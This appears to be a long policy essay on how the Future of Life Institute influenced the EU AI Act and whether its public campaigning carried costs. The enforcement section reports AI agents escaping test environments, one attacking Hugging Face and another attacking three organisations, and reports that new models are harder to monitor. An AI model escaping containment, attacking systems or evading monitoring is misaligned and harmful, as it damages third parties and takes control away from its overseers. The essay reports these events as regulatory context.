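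artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, on FLI's own website about the law, sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks it has in mind, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

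These duties are broad, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If a provider of a systemic-risk model does not follow the code, it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### Enforcement since August 2026

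For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to companies informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

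The first serious cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding details of leading developers' security, safety and copyright practices, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

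Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which FLI publishes. Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

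It is unclear whether the law applies to the two incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers have argued that the law therefore doesn't cover them. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a systemic-risk model, which would mean little if the law covered nothing before release. The answer may depend largely on whether the escaped models were already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, maintains that existing law can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

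FLI's 2022 proposal would not have avoided this dispute, because it required an outside assessment before a system went on sale and did not mention tests inside a company. But FLI was right a year later to insist that the law should cover systems that act.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU has amended the Act once, in June 2026, as part of an effort to simplify its digital laws. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes. The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It kept the rules for general-purpose models and gave the AI Office more power over systems that developers build on their own models.

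The EU is therefore enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft did not contain, before the high-risk rules that formed the core of that draft. A start-up that uses a language model to rank job applicants now has until December 2027 to meet its own duties, while the model's developer already has to supply documentation. DLA Piper says the amendment also strengthened the requirement for the two companies to have a written agreement covering the information and technical help the start-up needs to comply. The start-up still can't retrain the model, but it is in a better position than it would have been under the 2021 draft.

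### FLI's requests and the adopted law

The table compares what the Future of Life Institute asked for in May 2022 with the rules that apply in December 2026.

| FLI's request | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default, defined by what it is able to do | Covers models that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Kept |
| Meet the Act's full standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Testing and cybersecurity duties, only for systemic-risk models | Weakened |
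| Meet the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible" | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Weakened |
| Assess foreseeable misuse | Assess and reduce systemic risks, only for systemic-risk models | Weakened |
| Give safety information to users and other companies in the supply chain | Information for companies that build on the model, with an exemption for some open-source models | Kept, mainly for companies |
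| Check regularly for new risks | Continuing risk assessment and incident reports, only for systemic-risk models | Weakened |
| Register systems in a public EU database | Providers notify the Commission, which is to publish a list of systemic-risk models | Weakened |
| Undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale | No such assessment | Dropped |
| Treat both the developer and a company that adapts its system as providers | The developer is responsible for the model and the other company for its product | Kept in a different form |

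The final law gave developers duties of their own, as FLI wanted, and required them to tell other companies much of what FLI had asked for. FLI also wanted every developer to do safety work, but the law requires most of that work only for the largest models. That limit may be sensible, since FLI's definition was very broad.

The change to FLI's last request reduces the burden on companies that adapt models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases. The final law also avoids the ambiguity in FLI's drafting by regulating the model and the product separately.

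Some of FLI's later requests were more successful. In July 2023 Brakel and Uuk opposed the opt-out for developers who ruled out high-risk uses, and the final law does not contain one. They also wanted the duties written into the law itself rather than left to later Commission rules, and they were. The EU set up an AI Office inside the Commission rather than the new agency they had asked for. The Act does not include the "know your customer" checks.

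### No outside check before sale

Of the institute's requests, the outside assessment would have changed developers' behaviour most. A company that wanted to sell a new model in Europe would have had to convince an independent body first, and could have missed a launch date if it failed. Under the adopted law, no outsider has to approve a model before its release.

The Council's position of December 2022 had at least included a formal self-assessment. In their 2023 paper, Brakel and Uuk called this inadequate and said that trusting companies "to self-police" would not protect people's health, safety or rights. The final law has neither form of assessment for models, so on this point it is further from FLI's proposal than the Council's text was.

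The code of practice makes up for some of this. Its signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each systemic-risk model, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The Commission also asked about external evaluation in its first requests for information. But under the code, developers choose their own evaluators, who cannot stop a release.

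In November 2026, three policy organisations wrote to EU leaders, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. This is close to FLI's 2022 argument, with public authorities doing the checking.

The EU had practical reasons to reject FLI's proposal, since hardly any notified bodies could have assessed a large language model in 2022. That may be changing, as the 2026 amendment added official categories for notified bodies that assess generative AI and AI agents. However, these bodies will examine high-risk products, and general-purpose models still need no certificate. Europe probably could not have carried out FLI's proposal well at the time, but the EU could have written the requirement into the law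 and delayed its application, as it has now done with the high-risk rules.

### The ban on manipulation

FLI did somewhat better with its second major request, for a wider ban on AI that manipulates people. The final ban has been in force since February 2025.

| FLI's request, March 2022 | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the condition that a system must use subliminal techniques | Also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Mostly kept |
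| Cover effects that nobody intended | Covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour | Kept, with a limit |
| Cover harm to society at large | Covers harm to persons or groups of persons | Dropped |

The Council had already accepted the inclusion of unintended effects in December 2022. The wording on manipulative and deceptive techniques came later and was in the draft by 27 April 2023 (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act*, 2023). This wording improved on the Commission's text.

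The ban is still narrower than it looks. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system is banned only if it uses one of the forbidden techniques, distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. These requirements avoid the mistake in FLI's draft, which could have banned harmless persuasion.

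But it may also leave out FLI's best example, a recommendation system that leads people towards extremist groups. Such a system might harm people without using any "purposefully" manipulative technique, and a regulator would have to show that the recommendations caused the harm.

Other parts of the law do cover harm to society. The definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole", and the Commission counts harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the largest models must assess and reduce. This requirement is much weaker than a ban.

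### What would have happened without FLI

Rauh's 2019 study of Commission proposals implies a 45 to 60 per cent chance that the draft would have changed whatever FLI did, and the chance was surely higher for a law as long and disputed as the AI Act. The change itself is therefore almost no evidence of FLI's influence. The direction and timing of the changes are more informative.

FLI raised GPT-3 with lawmakers a few months before Slovenia added Article 52a, so it may have helped put general-purpose AI on the agenda. But 18 governments had also submitted comments, and if FLI did prompt the article, the initial result was the opposite of what FLI wanted.

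The best evidence that FLI influenced the law comes from 2022. Within a year the Council moved from an exemption to binding duties, and it finished before ChatGPT could have influenced the substance. FLI had singled out France and Czechia, the two countries that then drafted the changes, and had published legal text ready for use. This doesn't prove that French or Czech officials used its arguments. ALLAI had made the case about small companies first, and Voss and parliamentary committees were proposing their own amendments.

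The wording of the final law is also weak evidence of the institute's influence. In 2023 Brakel and Uuk proposed to define general-purpose AI by its "wide range of distinct and downstream tasks", regardless of how a company put it on the market. The adopted definition refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks" and also applies regardless of how the model reaches the market. But Brakel and Uuk said they had built their definition by combining the Council's and the Parliament's texts, and the negotiators, who were working from the same two texts, could easily have arrived at similar words.

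FLI's 2022 papers did not include the most important feature of the final rules, the division between ordinary models and those with systemic risk. In 2023 FLI preferred the Council's approach of treating all general-purpose systems alike, mainly because it thought companies would exploit a line between foundation models and the rest. A line based on computing power is harder to exploit, so FLI may not have minded it much.

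The release of ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the rules on language models. After it, almost no European politician could have defended an AI law that ignored these models, and the Parliament would very probably have written rules for them without FLI. If the chance of that was 90 per cent, FLI's work added at most ten percentage points to the chance of such rules. The 90 per cent is a guess, but a much lower figure is hard to justify.

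FLI's earlier work could have mattered in the last weeks of 2023. Because the Council had agreed to duties for developers a year before, France, Germany and Italy had to argue for abandoning a common position. Without that position, they could have presented the Parliament's rules as a hasty reaction to a popular chatbot, and might have won the codes of conduct they wanted. To the extent that FLI helped move the Council in 2022, this was probably its most valuable contribution to the law.

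FLI faced strong opposition. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, reported in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that Google and Microsoft had pressed the EU to put the duties on companies that use general-purpose AI rather than on those that develop it. *Byte by byte*, which the group published that November, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The number of meetings doesn't show how much influence they had, and the Commission was only one of the three institutions involved. But companies with that much access still failed to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act, which suggests that something much larger than FLI was working against them, most likely public alarm about ChatGPT.

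The companies avoided an outside assessment before sale, which FLI had been asking for since 2022. The Council, the Parliament and the final negotiators all left it out. FLI mostly failed to get measures that few governments were already inclined to accept.

The law's duty to assess the risk of losing control over AI reflects the influence of the AI risk community. Such a duty would have seemed eccentric in Brussels in 2021, when Brakel found that many people he met had not heard of long-term risks. FLI's 2022 paper on general-purpose AI did little to promote the idea and kept to bias, privacy and extremism. By 2023, Brakel and Uuk were writing about biological weapons and alignment failures, and the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of extinction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who for years helped run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, now chairs the independent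 scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Academics like him, most of whom never lobbied the way FLI did, also deserve some of the credit.

FLI's claim that it "helped shape" the AI Act is fair in the literal sense of "helped". It was early and persistent, and it probably made the Council's 2022 position somewhat stronger. The evidence falls well short of showing that Europe regulates general-purpose AI because of FLI.

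## Whether public advocacy had the costs its cautious colleagues feared

Supporters of the quiet approach feared that public campaigns could do harm as well as fail. Campaigners might set off a race between states, leave governments with bad rules, polarise opinion about AI and lose their own credibility. By the end of 2022 FLI had campaigned publicly for more than seven years, so some of these harms should have started to appear if the fears were right. But other groups worried about existential risk also approached governments in those years, so how much FLI's record can show depends on what FLI did differently.

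### Other groups that advised governments

In June 2021, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that describes itself as "founded to support policymakers", published *Future Proof*, a report for the British government. In it, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) stated their worries openly. They defined existential risk near the beginning, repeated Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and warned that human-level AI without human values would be an extreme risk.

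Their requests were much milder than their warnings. The chapter on AI makes five, three of which would cost a total of £2.3 million a year and pay for monitoring progress in AI, bringing technical experts into government and testing computer systems for weaknesses. They also wanted Britain to keep AI out of the command of its nuclear weapons. Elsewhere they asked for £35 million worth of computing power a year for safety research and other socially beneficial work. They invited officials to meet the experts or arrange a workshop.

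The fifth request was about autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system so narrowly that, according to Ord and colleagues, nothing in development anywhere would qualify. They asked the ministry to adopt a definition closer to those of other governments. This was much easier to grant than FLI's request for a ban on such weapons, and it might have helped the talks in Geneva, where states could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon.

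Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge helped to write *Future Proof*. In September 2021 the centre also answered a Cabinet Office call for evidence on national resilience with a submission that named existential risk in its title, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021). The committee behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) included the centre's co-founder Martin Rees and Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was a visiting researcher at the centre and had endorsed *Future Proof*. FLI had no comparable connections in Brussels.

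The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mostly published research, but some of its staff also dealt with policymakers. One of them, Markus Anderljung, contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, founded at Georgetown University in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, wrote for officials in Washington, mainly about national security.

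Other groups, then, also talked to governments and even mentioned extinction to them. FLI was unusual because it also addressed the general public, through films and mass letters, and asked for binding rules that armies and large companies were sure to resist. The quieter groups were open to regulation. Ord and colleagues, for example, wanted Britain to regulate machines that synthesise DNA, a case where they thought they knew what a good rule would be.

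### What FLI told each audience

In November 2020 FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre tried to persuade sceptical effective altruists that its campaign on autonomous weapons was worthwhile. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) described governing these weapons as "a dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Aguirre argued that both could lead to races between states and that both involved systems people might fail to predict or control. He thought military powers could most easily reach an agreement on autonomous weapons, because the public disliked them and no strong industry yet depended on them.

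He also argued that the weapons could help to start a nuclear war. He estimated that such a war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, so even a small increase in its probability would outweigh any soldiers' lives saved by using machines instead. Neither this calculation nor the idea of a dry run appears in the 2015 letter or *Slaughterbots*. The table compares FLI's wording over seven years.

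| Text | Main audience | Dangers mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | AI researchers | "Pitfalls" |
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | Governments and the press | An arms race, terrorism, assassination, ethnic killing |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | AI researchers and companies | Existential risks, among many others |
| *Slaughterbots*, November 2017 | The public and diplomats | Mass killing and political murder by small drones |
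| Aguirre's essay, November 2020 | Effective altruists | Nuclear war, and a race to build AGI |
| Brakel and Uuk's question session, January 2022 | Effective altruists | Existential risk from increasingly powerful AI |
| EU paper, May 2022 | European lawmakers | Bias, extremist content, leaks of personal data, a chatbot that encouraged suicide |

FLI mostly discussed existential risk with people who already took it seriously, and it even described itself differently to different audiences. In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk told effective altruists that FLI worked to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". Four months later, in its paper for European lawmakers, FLI wrote that it worked to promote the benefits of technology and reduce the "associated risks".

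One can see this as honest coalition-building. All the harms in the EU paper were real, and a duty to test a model for unexpected behaviour is useful whether one fears biased text or the end of humanity. On a public website, Brakel and Uuk argued that people who cared about discrimination also had reason to worry about general-purpose systems, and they named existential risk as a priority. Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that when Tegmark first addressed a European Parliament hearing, in March 2022, he stressed how quickly the technology was becoming more powerful and asked that general-purpose systems meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lawmakers could agree with him on this without sharing his views on superintelligence.

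A less generous reading is that FLI was cautious too. It campaigned publicly, but like its quieter colleagues it avoided telling most officials what worried it most. A lawmaker who read only the May 2022 paper could not have weighed FLI's main reason for writing it or guessed that FLI might later want much stricter rules.

The charge of dishonesty seems weak, since anyone who looked up FLI could have learned its purpose. But the pattern limits what FLI's experience can show. Before 2023, FLI rarely asked a government for a binding rule on the grounds that AI might cause human extinction, so it hardly tested how governments would react to that argument. In June 2021, *Future Proof* was more open with British ministers than FLI was with European lawmakers a year later.

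### A race between states

There is no public evidence that FLI's work led any government to start or expand a military AI programme. By the autumn of 2017, governments had plenty of other reasons to be interested, including AlphaGo's victories, Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI and power, and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Slaughterbots* is the work most likely to have had such an effect, since it publicised a cheap way to kill half a city, but the war in Ukraine gave armies a far better reason to buy small drones. Military planners rarely publish their reasons, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

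In Brussels, FLI appealed to international rivalry. In its May 2022 paper, it repeated ALLAI's warning that leaving general-purpose AI out of the law might put Europe at a disadvantage against the United States and China. The Armenian news site NEWS.am, summarising a Politico article from November 2022, reported that FLI played on European fears of American and Chinese dominance in technology. This was a fairly mild case of what Carrick Flynn had warned about, because the rivalry was over markets and FLI used it to argue for more regulation.

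The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of the quieter organisations, came closer to the competition between states that Flynn feared. He later worked there, and in 2020 he co-wrote a paper recommending that the United States and its allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The United States introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The controls may have slowed China's AI developers, but they also made it fairly clear to Beijing how important Washington considered AI. Expert advice to officials can probably contribute to a race between states at least as easily as a film can.

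### Rules that are hard to undo

FLI could hardly have locked governments into bad rules by the end of 2022, because it had not helped to produce any binding rule that was in force. California's resolution imposed no duties, the Geneva talks had produced no treaty, and the Council's position on the AI Act was a negotiating text. As late as February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory complained that both the Council and the Parliament had postponed the question of regulating general-purpose AI.

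FLI came close to supplying bad wording for an EU bill in its 2022 drafts on manipulation and on who counted as a provider, though EU governments adopted neither. That is somewhat reassuring, because many people work on an EU bill, but the drafts also suggest that the people who feared badly drafted requests had a point.

When Aguirre posted *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI gather, readers pressed him on this. One thought that a rule about autonomous weapons would be extremely complex and might fail. Requiring a human "in the loop", for instance, could mean that somebody in an office presses a button to confirm every attack without understanding it. This reader wanted campaigners to write a workable proposal first. FLI had started campaigning with its 2015 letter and backed a more precise proposal only six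 years later.

Another reader, Oliver, thought that most regulation did more harm than good. He complained that FLI took for granted that a good law on these weapons was possible and never explored when a law might backfire. Aguirre answered that there is always some policy, because without an agreement between states each army would still decide for itself what to build. He doubted that armies would decide better without advice from people who understood AI. He also thought that treaties such as the ban on biological weapons were a better comparison than domestic regulation, since that ban had left the biotechnology industry healthy and probably with a better reputation.

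Aguirre was right that doing nothing is also a choice. But this doesn't answer the complaint about FLI's standards, because a campaigner still has to show that the proposed policy is better than the alternatives. By 2022 FLI was at least writing its proposals as legal text and giving reasons for them, so critics could find the mistakes.

### Goodwill and trust

The same reader who worried about complexity feared that a weapons treaty would use up countries' and companies' goodwill toward global AI rules, leaving little for AGI. Aguirre doubted that goodwill was limited and expected one agreement to make the next easier. Neither view was properly tested, because states never concluded the treaty. Still, despite years of unproductive argument in Geneva, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That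 would probably have been harder if the weapons campaign had used up much goodwill.

Some people also told Aguirre that campaigning against autonomous weapons would antagonise the US government and armed forces, and so reduce the community's influence over other matters. He called this "terribly misguided", arguing that limits on the weapons would serve American security and that the government was made up of many agencies with different interests. The United States kept opposing a treaty, as it had before FLI got involved. In October 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, invited FLI to advise senators on AI, so it still had access to policymakers in Washington.

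Scott Alexander and others had worried more about offending the AI companies. DeepMind's leaders signed FLI's weapons letter in 2015, its principles in 2017 and its pledge in 2018, so they don't seem to have taken offence. But FLI had asked very little of them. Its first request that would have seriously inconvenienced AI developers was the outside assessment it proposed in Brussels in 2022. Google and Microsoft lobbied against duties for developers, but this was ordinary commercial opposition, and there is no sign that either company cut its safety research in response.

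There was little sign of political polarisation either. California's legislators endorsed the Asilomar principles with no votes against, European digital rights groups signed FLI's letter on general-purpose AI, and German researchers signed an open letter, coordinated by FLI, asking their next government to take a stronger position on autonomous weapons. This result is less impressive because FLI had chosen causes that most people either supported or had never thought about.

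The best evidence about FLI's credibility with officials comes from Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's aide in the European Parliament. According to NEWS.am, he said that FLI's staff were pragmatic and knew both the law and the technology, and that they sometimes worried too much but raised many good points. Zenner was a fairly sympathetic judge, since Voss had proposed a version of FLI's main request, but he could easily have dismissed FLI as alarmist.

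FLI lost more trust among its own colleagues. Oliver found its writing on weapons almost indistinguishable from that of the environmental movement, which he blamed for a great deal of harmful regulation. The viral videos and strong rhetoric gave him little confidence that anyone had asked whether regulation was a good idea. He thought that if FLI seemed untrustworthy about weapons, it would also be harder to win support for laws on AI alignment, which he considered more important. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian had already urged effective altruists to stay out of the campaign, arguing that the weapons were not worth opposing.

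These were a few people on two forums, and Oliver also told Aguirre that he found several of the arguments compelling. Still, the clearest loss of trust before 2023 was among people who already agreed that AI was dangerous, whereas colleagues had feared that campaigning would discredit the subject with officials.

### Attention to present harms

Other critics thought that FLI distracted people from more urgent threats by worrying about unlikely ones. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin digital rights group, makes a similar complaint about the wider debate. It takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that giving "outsized attention" to superintelligence and AGI undermines efforts to govern the capable models that already exist.

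Brakel answered that work on present and future dangers could "go hand in hand". He pointed to FLI's support for a statement by European Digital Rights that dealt mainly with discrimination and fairness. In the interview summarised by NEWS.am, he described plane crashes caused by an autopilot that nobody could overrule as a failure of AI safety, and expected such failures to become more harmful as systems became more powerful.

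FLI's work in Brussels up to 2022 supports him, since its main paper there dealt with present harms. The complaint fits FLI's public image better than its lobbying. Turchin mentions that some people in AI safety made the opposite complaint, that *Slaughterbots* distracted from future dangers.

Lawmakers have limited time, though, and any hour they spent with FLI was unavailable to other groups. It is very hard to measure whether this crowded out any particular cause. European Digital Rights presumably did not think it had, since it signed FLI's letter in October 2022.

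### Elon Musk and effective altruism

Support from Elon Musk, FLI's best-known backer, had both benefits and drawbacks. He followed his 2015 gift with another $4 million in 2021, according to VICE World News. When he bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed much of its staff, regulators took an interest, and NEWS.am reported that lawmakers might become nervous about talking to FLI.

Tegmark told VICE World News that Musk was only one of many prominent supporters and had no part in decisions about grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the board, is the only donor with a role in the organisation's decisions, and that it accepts no money from AI companies. Musk's two gifts add up to about 2 per cent of what Vitalik Buterin gave, which supports the claim of independence. But FLI had used Musk's name to attract attention since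 2015, so it could not expect people to forget the connection once he became unpopular.

FLI also denies any affiliation with effective altruism, which is formally true, but the ties were close. When Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, made a grant to FLI, it noted that FLI already had relationships with effective altruist groups on university campuses. Brakel and Uuk looked for a new colleague on the movement's forum. The connection became embarrassing in November 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ruined the reputation of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors.

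The quieter organisations also faced this problem, and some were closer to the movement than FLI was. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for fellows who would work on AI policy in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. A year later the press was treating the programme as one rich funder's way to gain influence over AI policy. When journalists discover private influence, it can look worse than a public campaign because nobody announced it.

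### The offer to a Swedish foundation

The most damaging episode for FLI had little to do with its lobbying. On 13 January 2023, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that Tegmark had signed a letter promising $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a website Expo described as pro-Nazi. The site had published Holocaust revisionism, and one of its editors had urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi group before Sweden's 2022 election.

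Five days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) said that FLI had sent a letter of intent in August 2022, before finishing its checks. FLI said it funded media projects about nuclear weapons and AI across the political spectrum, and had believed Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-centre paper critical of the establishment. On further checking, it found that the site endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. It paid nothing, and told the foundation in November that there would be no grant, before Expo first asked about it on 15 December.

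FLI also denied any nepotism. Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the site, but FLI said that he was not paid for this and that the proposal included no money for him.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that FLI sympathised with the site's politics, and Expo did not dispute that FLI had never paid the grant. But FLI handled the matter badly. A fairly short search should have turned up the editor-in-chief's January 2020 article questioning the Holocaust. When Expo asked about the grant, Tegmark replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia", although he had written in the August letter that this one was approved. After Expo showed him the letter, he stopped answering, and FLI's next substantial reply came from a law firm. FLI later explained that Tegmark's mother had died on the day of the first enquiry and that two other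 leaders were away. It apologised for the damage to people's confidence and promised to check unfamiliar applicants earlier.

A quiet research funder could have made the same mistake, but it would probably have attracted less coverage without a famous president and a connection to Musk, whom VICE mentioned in its story. The episode seems to have had little effect on FLI's advocacy. Ten weeks after Expo's article, FLI published its most widely discussed letter.

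### After the pause letter

In its pause letter of March 2023, FLI publicly warned about losing control of civilisation and asked leading AI companies to stop their most important work. Researchers who studied AI's present harms, including Margaret Mitchell, accused FLI of ignoring people whom AI was already hurting. Five months earlier, digital rights groups had signed FLI's letter to the EU.

Politicians who had ignored the subject also began to take sides. By 2026 President Trump was calling existential risk from AI a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). His administration also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). FLI's own coalition had meanwhile broadened, and according to SpaceWar it included an American teachers' union and conservative media figures.

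The calm before 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what came later, because few voters had heard of FLI's subject then and few companies had much money at stake in it. It is also unclear how much of the later hostility FLI would have avoided by being quieter. ChatGPT would have made AI a political issue anyway, and the administration targeted a movement that many of the quieter organisations belonged to, but that FLI says it is not part of.
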